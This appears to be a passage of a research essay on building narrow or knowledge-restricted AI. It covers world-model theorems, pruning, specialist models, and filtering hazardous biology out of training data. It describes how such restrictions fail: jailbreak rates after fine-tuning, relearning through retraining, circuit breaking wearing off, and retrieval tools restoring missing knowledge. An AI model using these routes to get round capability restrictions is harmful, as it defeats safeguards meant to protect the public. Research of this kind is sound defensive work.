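The orbit network predicted orbits superbly but did not learn the underlying physics. Nobody had restricted it, and its narrowness didn't prevent people from using it for other tasks. Someone who used it to calculate forces would have received wrong numbers with no warning. The example is therefore less reassuring than it first appears for people who want narrow systems to stay narrow.

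### Kepler or Newton

The network's failure to learn gravity also depended on details of its design. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treating each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the network had no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It never fully learned how the bins were arranged, which made it hard to calculate the distances that gravity depends on.

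Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simpler data, with one planet per orbit and positions given as ordinary numbers. They added random noise to the positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up when the network predicted many steps ahead. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

| Past positions visible | Accuracy in reading the force (R²) | Accuracy in reading the ellipse (R²) |
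|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The network seems to have fitted an ellipse to the planet's positions when it had 100 of them and continued along it, as Kepler might have done. When it had only two, it couldn't fit an ellipse well, but two are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and velocity, and the force then determines where it goes next.

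The network that saw 100 positions made better long-range predictions, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have chosen the network with the less general law. Restricting the inputs produced the more general law. Showing a system less may therefore not make it learn less, although hiding most of an orbit is very different from withholding a whole subject.

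Liu and colleagues used linear probes to show that the force can be read from the network's activations. Vafa and colleagues set a more demanding test, in which a network had to apply the law to a new task. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network with Newton's law would handle unfamiliar situations better, but they describe this as speculation.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can reliably reach many different goals in an environment must have learned how that environment behaves. The result applies to systems that have to achieve things in the world, which a predictor of moves or orbits doesn't have to do.

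The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to other states with fixed probabilities. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually reach any state from any other. A world model here is a list of estimates of these probabilities. This definition requires more than the board representation inside Othello-GPT provides, since that representation describes the current position but not what would happen after each possible move.

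The agent receives goals that consist of one or more steps in a fixed order, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". A goal can also offer a choice between such sequences. The *goal depth*, *n*, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The *failure rate*, *d*, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to depth *n*.

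Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show that someone who can observe only the agent's choices can calculate an estimate *P̂* whose error satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)) )

for any *n* greater than 1. Some worked values show how the bound behaves.

| True probability *P* | Failure rate *d* | Goal depth *n* | Largest possible error |
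|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 201 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 51 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 51 | 0.02 |

Halving the error takes about four times the depth. As the fourth row shows, an agent can be quite bad at its job and still reveal an accurate model if its goals are long enough. In the last row, the possible error is twice the probability, so an agent can meet the standard without learning much about rare events.

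### How either-or goals reveal the model

The proof works by giving the agent carefully chosen dilemmas. Suppose pressing a button turns on a light 70% of the time, and we want to find out whether a robot has learned this figure. We ask the robot to press the button ten times and to bet on whether the light will come on at most *r* times or more than *r* times. It declares its bet by its first action, such as stepping left or right.

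A capable robot bets on "more than 2" when *r* is 2 and on "at most 9" when *r* is 9. As we raise *r* from 0 to 10, it switches from one kind of bet to the other, and we can use the switching point to estimate roughly how often it acts as though the light will come on. With a true probability of 0.7, the chance of at most 6 successes is 35% and the chance of at most 7 is 62%, so the best possible robot switches at 7 and we estimate the probability at about 7 in 10. More presses give a finer estimate and also make the goal deeper, which is why depth appears in the formula. A less capable robot may switch a little early or late, so its choices only narrow the estimate to a range.

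We can repeat the procedure for every state and action to recover the whole model. The theorem shows only that the robot's behaviour contains this information, so the robot might never consult anything like a list of probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

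### Agents that look one step ahead

The guarantee doesn't hold for myopic agents, meaning here agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues show in their second theorem that even if such an agent is perfect at its job, its choices put no useful limit on any of the probabilities. Suppose it can press one of two buttons to turn on a light at once. It only has to know which button is more likely to work, so it presses the same one whether the chances are 90% and 60% or 51% and 50%. An observer can't work out either figure from that choice.

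Hubinger suggested myopia as one way to keep STEM AI safe. This theorem gives the idea some support, because a myopic agent doesn't need a model of what its actions lead to. But it could still have one, just as Othello-GPT learned to encode the board even though it was trained only to predict the next move. The theorem also covers only what an observer can learn from the agent's choices, and the agent's internal activations may contain more.

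*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removes two assumptions from the main theorem. Its version covers agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose partly at random. It also requires competence at far fewer goals.

Random choices make the model harder to recover. With *P* = 0.5, a failure rate of zero and a depth of 201, the possible error for an agent that makes random choices in a fully visible environment is about 0.07 instead of 0.05. The failure rate must also be below one half. In the button example, a robot that tossed a coin to choose between the two bets would always do at least half as well as the best robot, but we would learn nothing from its choices.

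### A deep model of a small world

In the title of the paper by Richens and colleagues, "general" means competent at many goals in one environment. The environment in their experiment had 20 states and 5 actions, so a complete model of it is a list of at most 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. When the goal depth rises from 51 to 201, the guaranteed upper limit on the error in each probability halves, but the list stays the same length. An agent could therefore have an almost perfect model of this environment without having a model of anything else.

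Other researchers use the word more broadly. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes generalist agents as working across many environments, such as homes, restaurants and offices, and needing knowledge they can carry between them. Large language models have some of this breadth. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers read the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical figures from Llama-2's activations. Such a model covers much more of the world than the 20-state agent's small, accurate model, though perhaps not very accurately.

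The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a capable system must outgrow its domain, because a narrow environment requires only a narrow model, however skilled the agent becomes. The model has to widen when someone enlarges the environment or adds goals that depend on parts of it the agent could previously ignore. A warehouse robot that only fetches boxes doesn't need to know what happens when someone pulls the fire alarm, but it does need to know if its owner makes it responsible for evacuating the building. If the owner also connects it to email, its success may start to depend on how people answer messages, and then it will have to learn something about that.

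A lack of knowledge does much less to keep a system to one kind of task within an environment. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model of an environment is enough, in principle, to work out how to pursue any well-defined goal in it. A robot that can carry out long and varied delivery jobs has probably learned most of what it would need to block the exits. If its owner wants it only to deliver boxes, something other than a lack of knowledge has to ensure that.

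An agent can need more knowledge to work in a new environment than to pursue a new goal in its old one. Richens and colleagues give the example of two things that always change together in one environment. An agent that stays there can predict both without learning which causes the other, but it needs that causal knowledge if it moves somewhere the link is broken. The orbit network had a related problem because its training never required it to separate the force from the path.

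An environment's boundary is much harder to define outside a simulation. For a system that designs drugs, the environment is mostly chemistry if the goal is to find a molecule that binds to a certain protein in a test tube. If the goal is to get a new drug approved, the environment also includes patients, doctors and regulators, because their decisions affect whether the system succeeds. An agent that could reliably get drugs approved would need to have learned a good deal about people, even though its owner might see approval as just a few more steps in the same job.

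## An attempt to build a strong but narrow network

According to the theorem of Richens and colleagues, an agent that works in a small environment needs a model of that environment and nothing else. The theorem doesn't explain how to build such an agent. A network might have to learn other things first, as a pupil needs arithmetic before algebra, and those things might be hard to remove afterwards. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied both problems on artificial puzzles and then tried to make narrow networks for handwritten digits and computer code.

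### A puzzle made of smaller puzzles

The *parity* of a set of bits is 1 if the set contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. In the puzzle, called *compositional multitask sparse parity*, a network receives a string of bits and has to give the parity of some of them without being told which ones. The string starts with a few control bits that work as switches. Each switch selects a fixed set of positions among the remaining bits, and if several switches are on, the network has to give the parity of the bits at all the selected positions together.

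A tiny version has two switches and six other bits. Switch A selects positions 1 and 4, switch B selects positions 2 and 6, and positions 3 and 5 are never used. Suppose the six bits are 1 0 1 1 0 1.

| Switches on | Positions that count | Their bits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| B | 2, 6 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The answer for A and B together is the parity of their separate answers, 0 and 1, so a network that can already solve the small puzzles has very little left to learn.

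The real version had four switches, each selecting four of 64 bits, so the combination depended on 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each from a different random starting point, on an equal mix of the four simple puzzles and the combination. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of them learned the combination. These networks typically needed at most 200 million examples, of which a fifth, about 40 million, showed the combination. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the combination alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples.

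The reason is that, with parity, a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than a coin toss, because the missing bit flips the answer half the time. Almost no small adjustment therefore reduces the error until the network has found nearly all the positions. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that, for a common type of network, the number of training steps needed to learn the parity of *k* bits out of *d* grows at least as fast as *d*^(*k*−1). Ignoring constant factors, that is about 262,000 for 4 bits out of 64 and about 10²⁷ for 16.

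Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network computes the four small parities in its first layer and combines them in its second, so it never has to find all 16 positions at once. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster than networks with one, even with about the same number of parameters. But the single-layer networks also did better on the mix than networks trained on the combination alone, and dividing the work between layers can't explain that.

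Partial credit also matters in reinforcement learning. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) shows that if partly correct reasoning improves a model's chance of reward, the number of training rounds grows at most with the square of the number of reasoning steps. Otherwise, the number of rounds may grow exponentially.

The "broad" training here added only puzzles that were components of the hard one. The experiment therefore supports teaching a chess program endgames, but gives no reason to teach it unrelated subjects. A developer who knew every component of a job could train the system on only those and stay inside the domain. For most real jobs nobody has such a list, and training on everything is a convenient way to cover prerequisites that nobody has identified.

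Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and don't know whether effects on real tasks are nearly as strong. They point out that self-driving cars can do without a large collection of text. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) introduces a version of the puzzle in which the order of combination matters, so the task can't be reduced to a single large parity, but its inputs are still random bits.

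### Taking the extra skills out again

If a network needs breadth only while it learns, a developer could train it broadly and then narrow it by *pruning*, which means deleting parts of the trained network, such as individual neurons. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of puzzles, then tried to keep the ability to solve one family's combined puzzle while removing the ability to solve the other's. They deleted each neuron in turn, measured how much this changed the error on the puzzle they wanted to keep, and pruned the neurons with the smallest effect first. Performance usually dropped quickly, but they could often restore it with 1,000 steps of further training. That is too little training to learn the puzzle from scratch, so the pruned networks must have kept some of what they had learned.

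The unwanted skill often survived too. Even when the researchers pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining could often bring back part of the unwanted one. Some neurons mattered to most of the puzzles in both families. The amount of overlap depended heavily on the random starting point, and in some networks pruning did remove the unwanted skill. If a developer relied on pruning to restrict what a system knows, the system's owner might accidentally undo the restriction by fine-tuning on new data.

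A penalty called the *group lasso* worked much better. It treats all the weights attached to one neuron as a group and adds up the lengths of the groups:

*R* = Σ_g √( Σ_(i in g) θᵢ² )

where θᵢ is a weight and *g* runs over the neurons. Training then minimises the error on the wanted puzzle plus λ*R*, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Two neurons with weights 3 and 4 each have length 5, so together they cost 10. A single neuron with weights 5 and 5 has the same total of squared weights and costs only about 7.1. The penalty therefore favours packing a skill into few neurons and shrinking the others to nothing.

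After 10,000 steps of this training, Michaud and colleagues could prune the network further, and retraining no longer recovered performance on the unwanted puzzle at any level of pruning. This is their best evidence that a developer can train a network broadly and still end up with a narrow one, but it comes from a tiny network and two skills whose boundaries they set themselves.

### Digits, Python and translation

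The later experiments compare pruning with *distillation*, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". If the teacher gives a picture an 80% probability of being an 8 and a 15% probability of being a 3, the student can learn that the two digits look alike, which it couldn't learn from the label "8" alone.

Michaud and colleagues started with a network that recognised 98.7% of handwritten digits and wanted a small one that recognised only even digits, with at least 97% accuracy. For a network of a given size, pruning followed by retraining needed fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch. This method could also shrink the network further, since the others couldn't reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

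For language models, the narrow task was to predict the next fragment of text in Python code. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model from Meta, and retrained it on Python. In tentative results, this beat both training from scratch and distilling a larger Llama model, for a given model size and amount of data. The group lasso made the model easier to prune but slightly worse at Python, and pruning first and recovering the lost performance afterwards was more efficient.

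The researchers then deleted parts at random, and after retraining, the model did about as well as when they had deleted the parts scored as least important. Evidently the scores hadn't identified a separate set of Python neurons. They also didn't test what the digit and language models could still do outside their narrow tasks. The pruned Llama was small and good at Python, but it may have kept a fair amount of knowledge about unrelated subjects such as Roman history. The penalty that had cleanly removed a skill from the puzzle networks also did not work best here, so I would count the Python result as evidence about compression, with very little bearing on safety.

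Skills may be easier to separate in a *mixture-of-experts* model, which contains many parallel blocks called experts and sends each fragment of text through only a few of them. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) recorded which experts OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B used when translating, and deleted the least used. With half the experts deleted and no retraining, the model's average score on one test fell only from 0.942 to 0.930. Choosing experts by use worked far better than choosing at random. The smaller model could also handle specialised texts and three languages that were not used to decide which experts to delete. This breadth is useful in a translator, but it suggests the model still contained a lot of knowledge about the world, as Drexler expected of translators.

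Fine-tuning sometimes acts through only a few parts of a network. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) copied internal signals from fine-tuned models into the general model they came from. Five of 408 components reproduced more than 90% of the increase in the reference answer's probability on general-knowledge and biomedical questions, but only 34% on school mathematics. On the general-knowledge questions, 89% of this increase came from predicting where the answer ends, and accuracy stayed at chance. The five components had mostly learned the answer format, so the result doesn't conflict with the finding that skills are spread across the network.

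Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, specify what a model should keep and try to remove everything else. They fine-tuned small language models on medical instructions while pushing them towards random predictions on text the models had generated themselves. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, ordinary medical fine-tuning raised the success rate of one set of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around safety training, from 18% to 60%. Exclusive unlearning reduced the rate to 0.1%, with about the same medical accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning. Part of this restriction applies to the model's outputs, because a separate check replaces near-random answers with a fixed refusal. A low jailbreak rate also doesn't show how quickly new training could restore the other skills, which is the test that the pruned puzzle networks failed.

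### Specialists that general models overtook

In 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced a language model with 50 billion parameters. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes how the training data deliberately mixed financial documents that the company had collected over forty years with general text, so the model wasn't especially narrow. A few months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of GPT-4 and of small models trained for a single task.

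| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a series of questions about financial reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
| Judging the sentiment of financial news and posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |

GPT-4 did much better than the small models on tasks that required several steps of reasoning, perhaps partly because it was bigger. The small models did better at classifying headlines and finding names, where the form of the answer never changes. They could also be brittle. The name-finding model scored 82.7 after training on documents similar to those in the test, and 17.2 after training on general text.

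*FinLoRA* (2025) reports that FinGPT, made by cheaply fine-tuning open general models, surpassed BloombergGPT. In April 2026 Bloomberg's head of Terminal products, Wayne Barlow, called BloombergGPT a research model that is "not used at all in any of our products", according to A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg's ASKB Roadmap*. The company now combines commercial models, open models and smaller models of its own, and picks whichever is fast enough or best for each task.

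The evidence from medicine is more mixed. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, an early success in which a general model with elaborate prompting matched or beat models fine-tuned for medicine on standard tests. On *LiveMedBench*, the medical model Baichuan M3 scored 25.6%, far behind GPT-5.2 but well ahead of Google's general model Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 18.3%.

In a newer comparison, doctors preferred a specialized tool to general-purpose models. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American physicians to compare anonymous answers from OpenEvidence, a clinical tool, with answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. On accuracy, OpenEvidence won more often than it lost, by 25 percentage points. Gemini and Claude won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost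 more often than it won, by 21 points.

OpenEvidence supplied the main set of questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the doctors it emailed completed the evaluation. Feng and colleagues mention another study in which general tools did better on questions from an organisation's ChatGPT system. Each kind of tool may have had an advantage on the questions its own users ask. But OpenEvidence also won on an independent set of questions, by a smaller margin of 14 points.

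None of this establishes that narrow knowledge is enough for medicine, because the experiment compared finished products, and their underlying networks may be quite general. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, Google's medical model, did only slightly worse on general tests than the general models of the same size. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* warns that differences in the models' age and size also make these comparisons harder to interpret.

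Translation allows a somewhat fairer comparison. Meta built NLLB-200 purely for translation, and Martin and colleagues tested its 3.3-billion-parameter version against TranslateGemma, a 4.3-billion-parameter general model that Google had trained further on translation. TranslateGemma scored 0.945 to NLLB's 0.918 on one test and 0.852 to 0.784 on another. TranslateGemma isn't much bigger, but it is several years newer, which may account for some of the gap.

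### Chess, proteins and weather

Some specialist systems have done extremely well without being built on a general model. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, and beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest engines. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020 to judge positions, and later trained new versions partly on data from another engine, Leela Chess Zero. They gave the network more varied data, but every example was still a chess position.

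In 2020, AlphaFold 2 won the main international contest in predicting protein structures by a wide margin. It learned from structures that laboratories had measured and from the sequences of related proteins. Those sequences are informative because parts of a protein that touch each other tend to change together as proteins evolve. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, followed in 2024 and also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. These additions widened the domain to include more chemistry, but not human conversation.

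Google DeepMind trained GraphCast (2023), a weather forecasting model, on about four decades of reconstructed global weather. It beat the leading conventional forecast on roughly 90% of 1,380 measures. The reconstruction combines observations with a physical model, so the training data contained meteorologists' knowledge even though it included no textbooks. In 2025 the European weather centre began running its own machine-learned forecast alongside its physical one.

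Microsoft went further with Aurora, training it on a wide range of weather and climate data and then fine-tuning it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms. Waves and storms are physical processes, but air pollution also depends partly on when people drive and heat their homes, so adding it brought traces of human behaviour into the data, much as electricity demand does.

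### When narrow data is enough

In chess, protein folding and weather forecasting, the inputs contain most of what determines the answer. A chess position and the rules determine which moves are good, and nobody's intentions change how a protein folds. But a question about a company's accounts may depend on law, accountants' habits and what the person asking really wants to know. General text contains a great deal about all of these.

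These domains also let a network improve gradually. A forecast with roughly the right air pressure is roughly right, and a chess program that has learned only to protect its queen will win more games than one that hasn't. AlphaZero always played an opponent about as strong as itself, so it faced easy problems before hard ones without anyone designing lessons. The 16-bit parity puzzle doesn't allow gradual improvement, because learning most of it doesn't make a network's answers any better. Narrow training can still work in a domain with hard combinations like that if the data includes the simpler parts.

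As with STEM AI, it also helps if measurements or rules, rather than people, can score the answers. If the form of the task is fixed, the model may need very little knowledge. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with only 0.1 billion parameters that sorted one hospital's patient requests better than much larger models. Only the small model had trained on that hospital's data, so the comparison was uneven, but that may not matter to a hospital choosing a sorting program.

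It is less clear whether a narrow network could match general models in programming, law or general medicine. Michaud and colleagues think the answer depends on what makes general models capable. If a model is a large collection of separate skills, a developer should be able to move the relevant ones into a smaller network. If its ability comes from a single method of reasoning, a specialist as strong as the best general models may be hard to build.

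New uses can move a task from one group to the other. A weather forecasting model can take in data from more satellites and more years of measurements without learning anything about people, but a farmer who wants to ask it whether to harvest on Thursday needs a system that understands language. The weather service could add a general language model to handle such questions without changing the forecasting model.

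## Language models trained without medicine or hazardous biology

A weather service that adds a general language model to its forecasts gets a system that contains information about far more than weather, perhaps including biology that could help someone make a weapon. Some developers therefore keep the general model but remove a single subject. Like STEM AI, this approach restricts the model's knowledge, but it removes much less.

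Removing a subject from a model after training is hard. When Michaud and colleagues pruned an unwanted skill from their puzzle networks, a little retraining could often bring part of it back. In *data filtering*, developers remove material on the subject from the data before training, so that the model doesn't learn it.

This matters most for *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer can't monitor how people use them, block dangerous answers or recall the copies, and users can fine-tune them on whatever they like. Earlier safeguards for such models usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had never learned a subject would withstand more of this training.

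### Filtering whole documents

Training data for a language model contains hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter has to use little computing power on each one. In the first stage, a program looks for words on a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents related to hazardous biology. More than 90% of the training documents contain few enough of these words to skip the second stage. The rest go to a *classifier*, a small network that predicts whether the text as a whole is about the hazardous subject. For example, the word list might flag a school textbook that mentions pathogens, which the classifier would then clear. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

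O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stronger filter that skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list had flagged. It removed 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. A weaker filter, which applied the classifier to that final set, removed 4.96% of it.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens, so the models given filtered data were trained on some of the remaining text twice.

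The researchers gave the models a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, close to the score of about 50% at which they had stopped training the unfiltered model. They therefore removed the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, while their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no apparent loss.

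They also tried adding false texts about the subject, which a language model had produced by rewriting real papers. This wasn't clearly better than filtering, and fine-tuning on the false texts often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the texts made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Adding data after training

Owners often fine-tune a finished model on new data to adapt it to new work. A stable restriction has to survive this fine-tuning, even when it isn't meant to break the restriction.

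O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to hazardous biology. Some of these models were protected by *circuit breaking*, one of the best earlier safeguards, which trains a finished model so that text on the forbidden subject scrambles its internal activations. This protection quickly wore off. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change, presumably because those models had no hidden knowledge for the new training to uncover.

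The researchers next retrained the models on the removed subject. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the earlier safeguards could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is still not much training in absolute terms, and that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power. The harmless dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise.

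A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its appointment letters is unlikely to restore the model's knowledge of hazardous biology by accident, but a vaccine company that fine-tunes one on its research archive might, unless it filters the archive first.

### Filtering single words

Filtering out whole documents to remove a subject leaves some of it in and discards a lot of other text, because many documents mention a subject only in passing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as its test subject and found that only about 23% of the training documents contained no medical tokens. In the documents that a classifier judged to be medical, only half the tokens were medical.

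Language models can learn something about a subject from passing mentions alone. GPT-2, an early model that OpenAI trained on English documents, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous abilities, which their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have. Their definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but leaves out psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and childcare. Someone else could reasonably have defined medicine differently, and a model with this restriction may know about vaccination campaigns without knowing much about what a vaccine does.

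Next they needed a label for every token. They used a tool that separates the activations of an existing language model into thousands of features, many with a recognisable topic, and found 600 medical ones. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to suitable neighbouring tokens. Running this process on all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security.

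Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens. In *loss masking*, the tokens stay in the input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In *removal*, a blank marker replaces them in the input.

With either method, the largest models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and about as well in other subjects. In written answers, one model blamed botulism, a form of poisoning usually caused by contaminated food, on bullying and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, both models, and another trained without medical documents, began to discuss the temperature. The unfiltered model answered both questions sensibly.

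### What a 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford express the strength of a filter as a *compute slowdown*. They train a filtered model with a certain amount of computing power, *C*_f, and measure its *loss* on medical papers, which is higher the worse it predicts the text. Then they work out how much computing power, *C*_u, an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

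*s* = *C*_f / *C*_u

The largest models trained without medical tokens predicted medical text about as well as unfiltered models trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing medical documents instead was equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power.

A 7,000-fold slowdown raises loss by far less than a factor of 7,000, because loss falls slowly as computing power *C* grows, roughly in proportion to *C*^(−α) for some small number α. With equal computing power, a slowdown of *s* therefore makes the filtered model's loss *s*^α times the unfiltered model's. If α were 0.05 (a figure chosen only for illustration), a slowdown of 7,000 would raise the loss by about 56%, and a slowdown of 30 would raise it by about 19%.

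Rathi and Radford separately tested how much medical text it would take to teach their models medicine later, which the slowdown does not measure. They fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one. For comparison, they did the same with an unfiltered model that had undergone *unlearning*, further training meant to erase a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text as the unlearned model, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. These margins are useful, but much smaller than the 7,000-fold slowdown.

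The slowdown also grew with the size of the model. Suppose that loss on medical text falls as *C*^(−β) for filtered models, with β smaller than α because they learn less from each increase in computing power. Setting the two losses equal gives

*s* ∝ *C*^(1 − β/α)

If β were half of α, a hundred times more computing power would make the slowdown ten times larger. A bigger model trained on the same filtered data would therefore have a larger disadvantage in medicine.

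That trend is encouraging for stability, but it may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a much more capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples left in its training data, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. In their experiments, larger models also needed less retraining to recover medicine, relative to the computing power used for their original training.

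Developers also have to filter from the beginning. In a test on models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. Any data added later needs filtering too. Developers can reuse the same classifier as long as it detects the subject in the new material, which might be difficult if the material is in another language or uses terms that weren't in the classifier's training data.

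### Storing a subject in removable weights

Even a good filter makes mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the hazardous-biology classifier in O'Brien and colleagues' work was set to find 98% of the relevant material, more than half of what it flagged was irrelevant. Shilov and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of such mistakes by letting the model learn the unwanted subject in a part of the network that they could delete afterwards.

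The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small share of each layer's weights for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles updated the whole network. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

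Some unlabelled articles also contained biology, but the method still worked surprisingly well. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, related text mostly changes those weights, even without a label. Shilov and colleagues tested this in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the subject to remove. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only about as well as an ordinary model trained with 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% as many. The leak of Spanish into the remaining weights shrank as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest of these models is tiny.

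The separation began during training, so there was much less to disentangle than in Michaud and colleagues' puzzle networks. The separation also lasted. The researchers fine-tuned several versions of the Wikipedia model until each matched an unfiltered model at biology.

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to restore it (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 |
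| Filtering out biology articles | 85 |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 92 |

Deleting the weights worked as well as the broadest filter, without discarding all the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. This approach needed about 5% or 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

A single training run also produces two models, so a developer could give approved biologists the complete network and everyone else the version without the reserved weights. Rathi and Radford suggest a similar arrangement for filtered models, in which a developer could retrain the missing subject into a copy. In either case, the restriction depends partly on who can get the complete version, not only on what the public version has learned.

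### When the missing knowledge arrives in the prompt

All these methods limit what a model learns in training. They don't limit what it can read while it runs.

O'Brien and colleagues wrote a second test, with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. In the "closed-book" version, the model saw only the question and the possible answers. In the "open-book" version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version because they could still read the abstract, though they knew little about the subject.

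A filtered model can take in a great deal of unrelated data without regaining the missing subject, but its owner can restore some of its ability in that subject by connecting it to a search tool. This seriously limits the stability of the restriction, and it is why Drexler's argument also requires restricted inputs. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness.

It is less clear how much danger this adds. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the same tool without the model. Their test also required only an answer contained in one short text. Planning and carrying out a long project from dozens of retrieved papers would be much harder, and someone who has never studied a subject may not know what to search for. Rathi and Radford add that a capable model without the background knowledge would have to reason about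 the subject at length, which would give monitoring programs more to detect. But a strong model can read quickly and explain what it reads, so comparing it with a search engine alone may understate how much it could help.

Circuit breaking partly fills this gap. It made models worse at answering questions on the subject even when the prompt contained the answer, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either method alone. However, none of the combinations that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood every attack.

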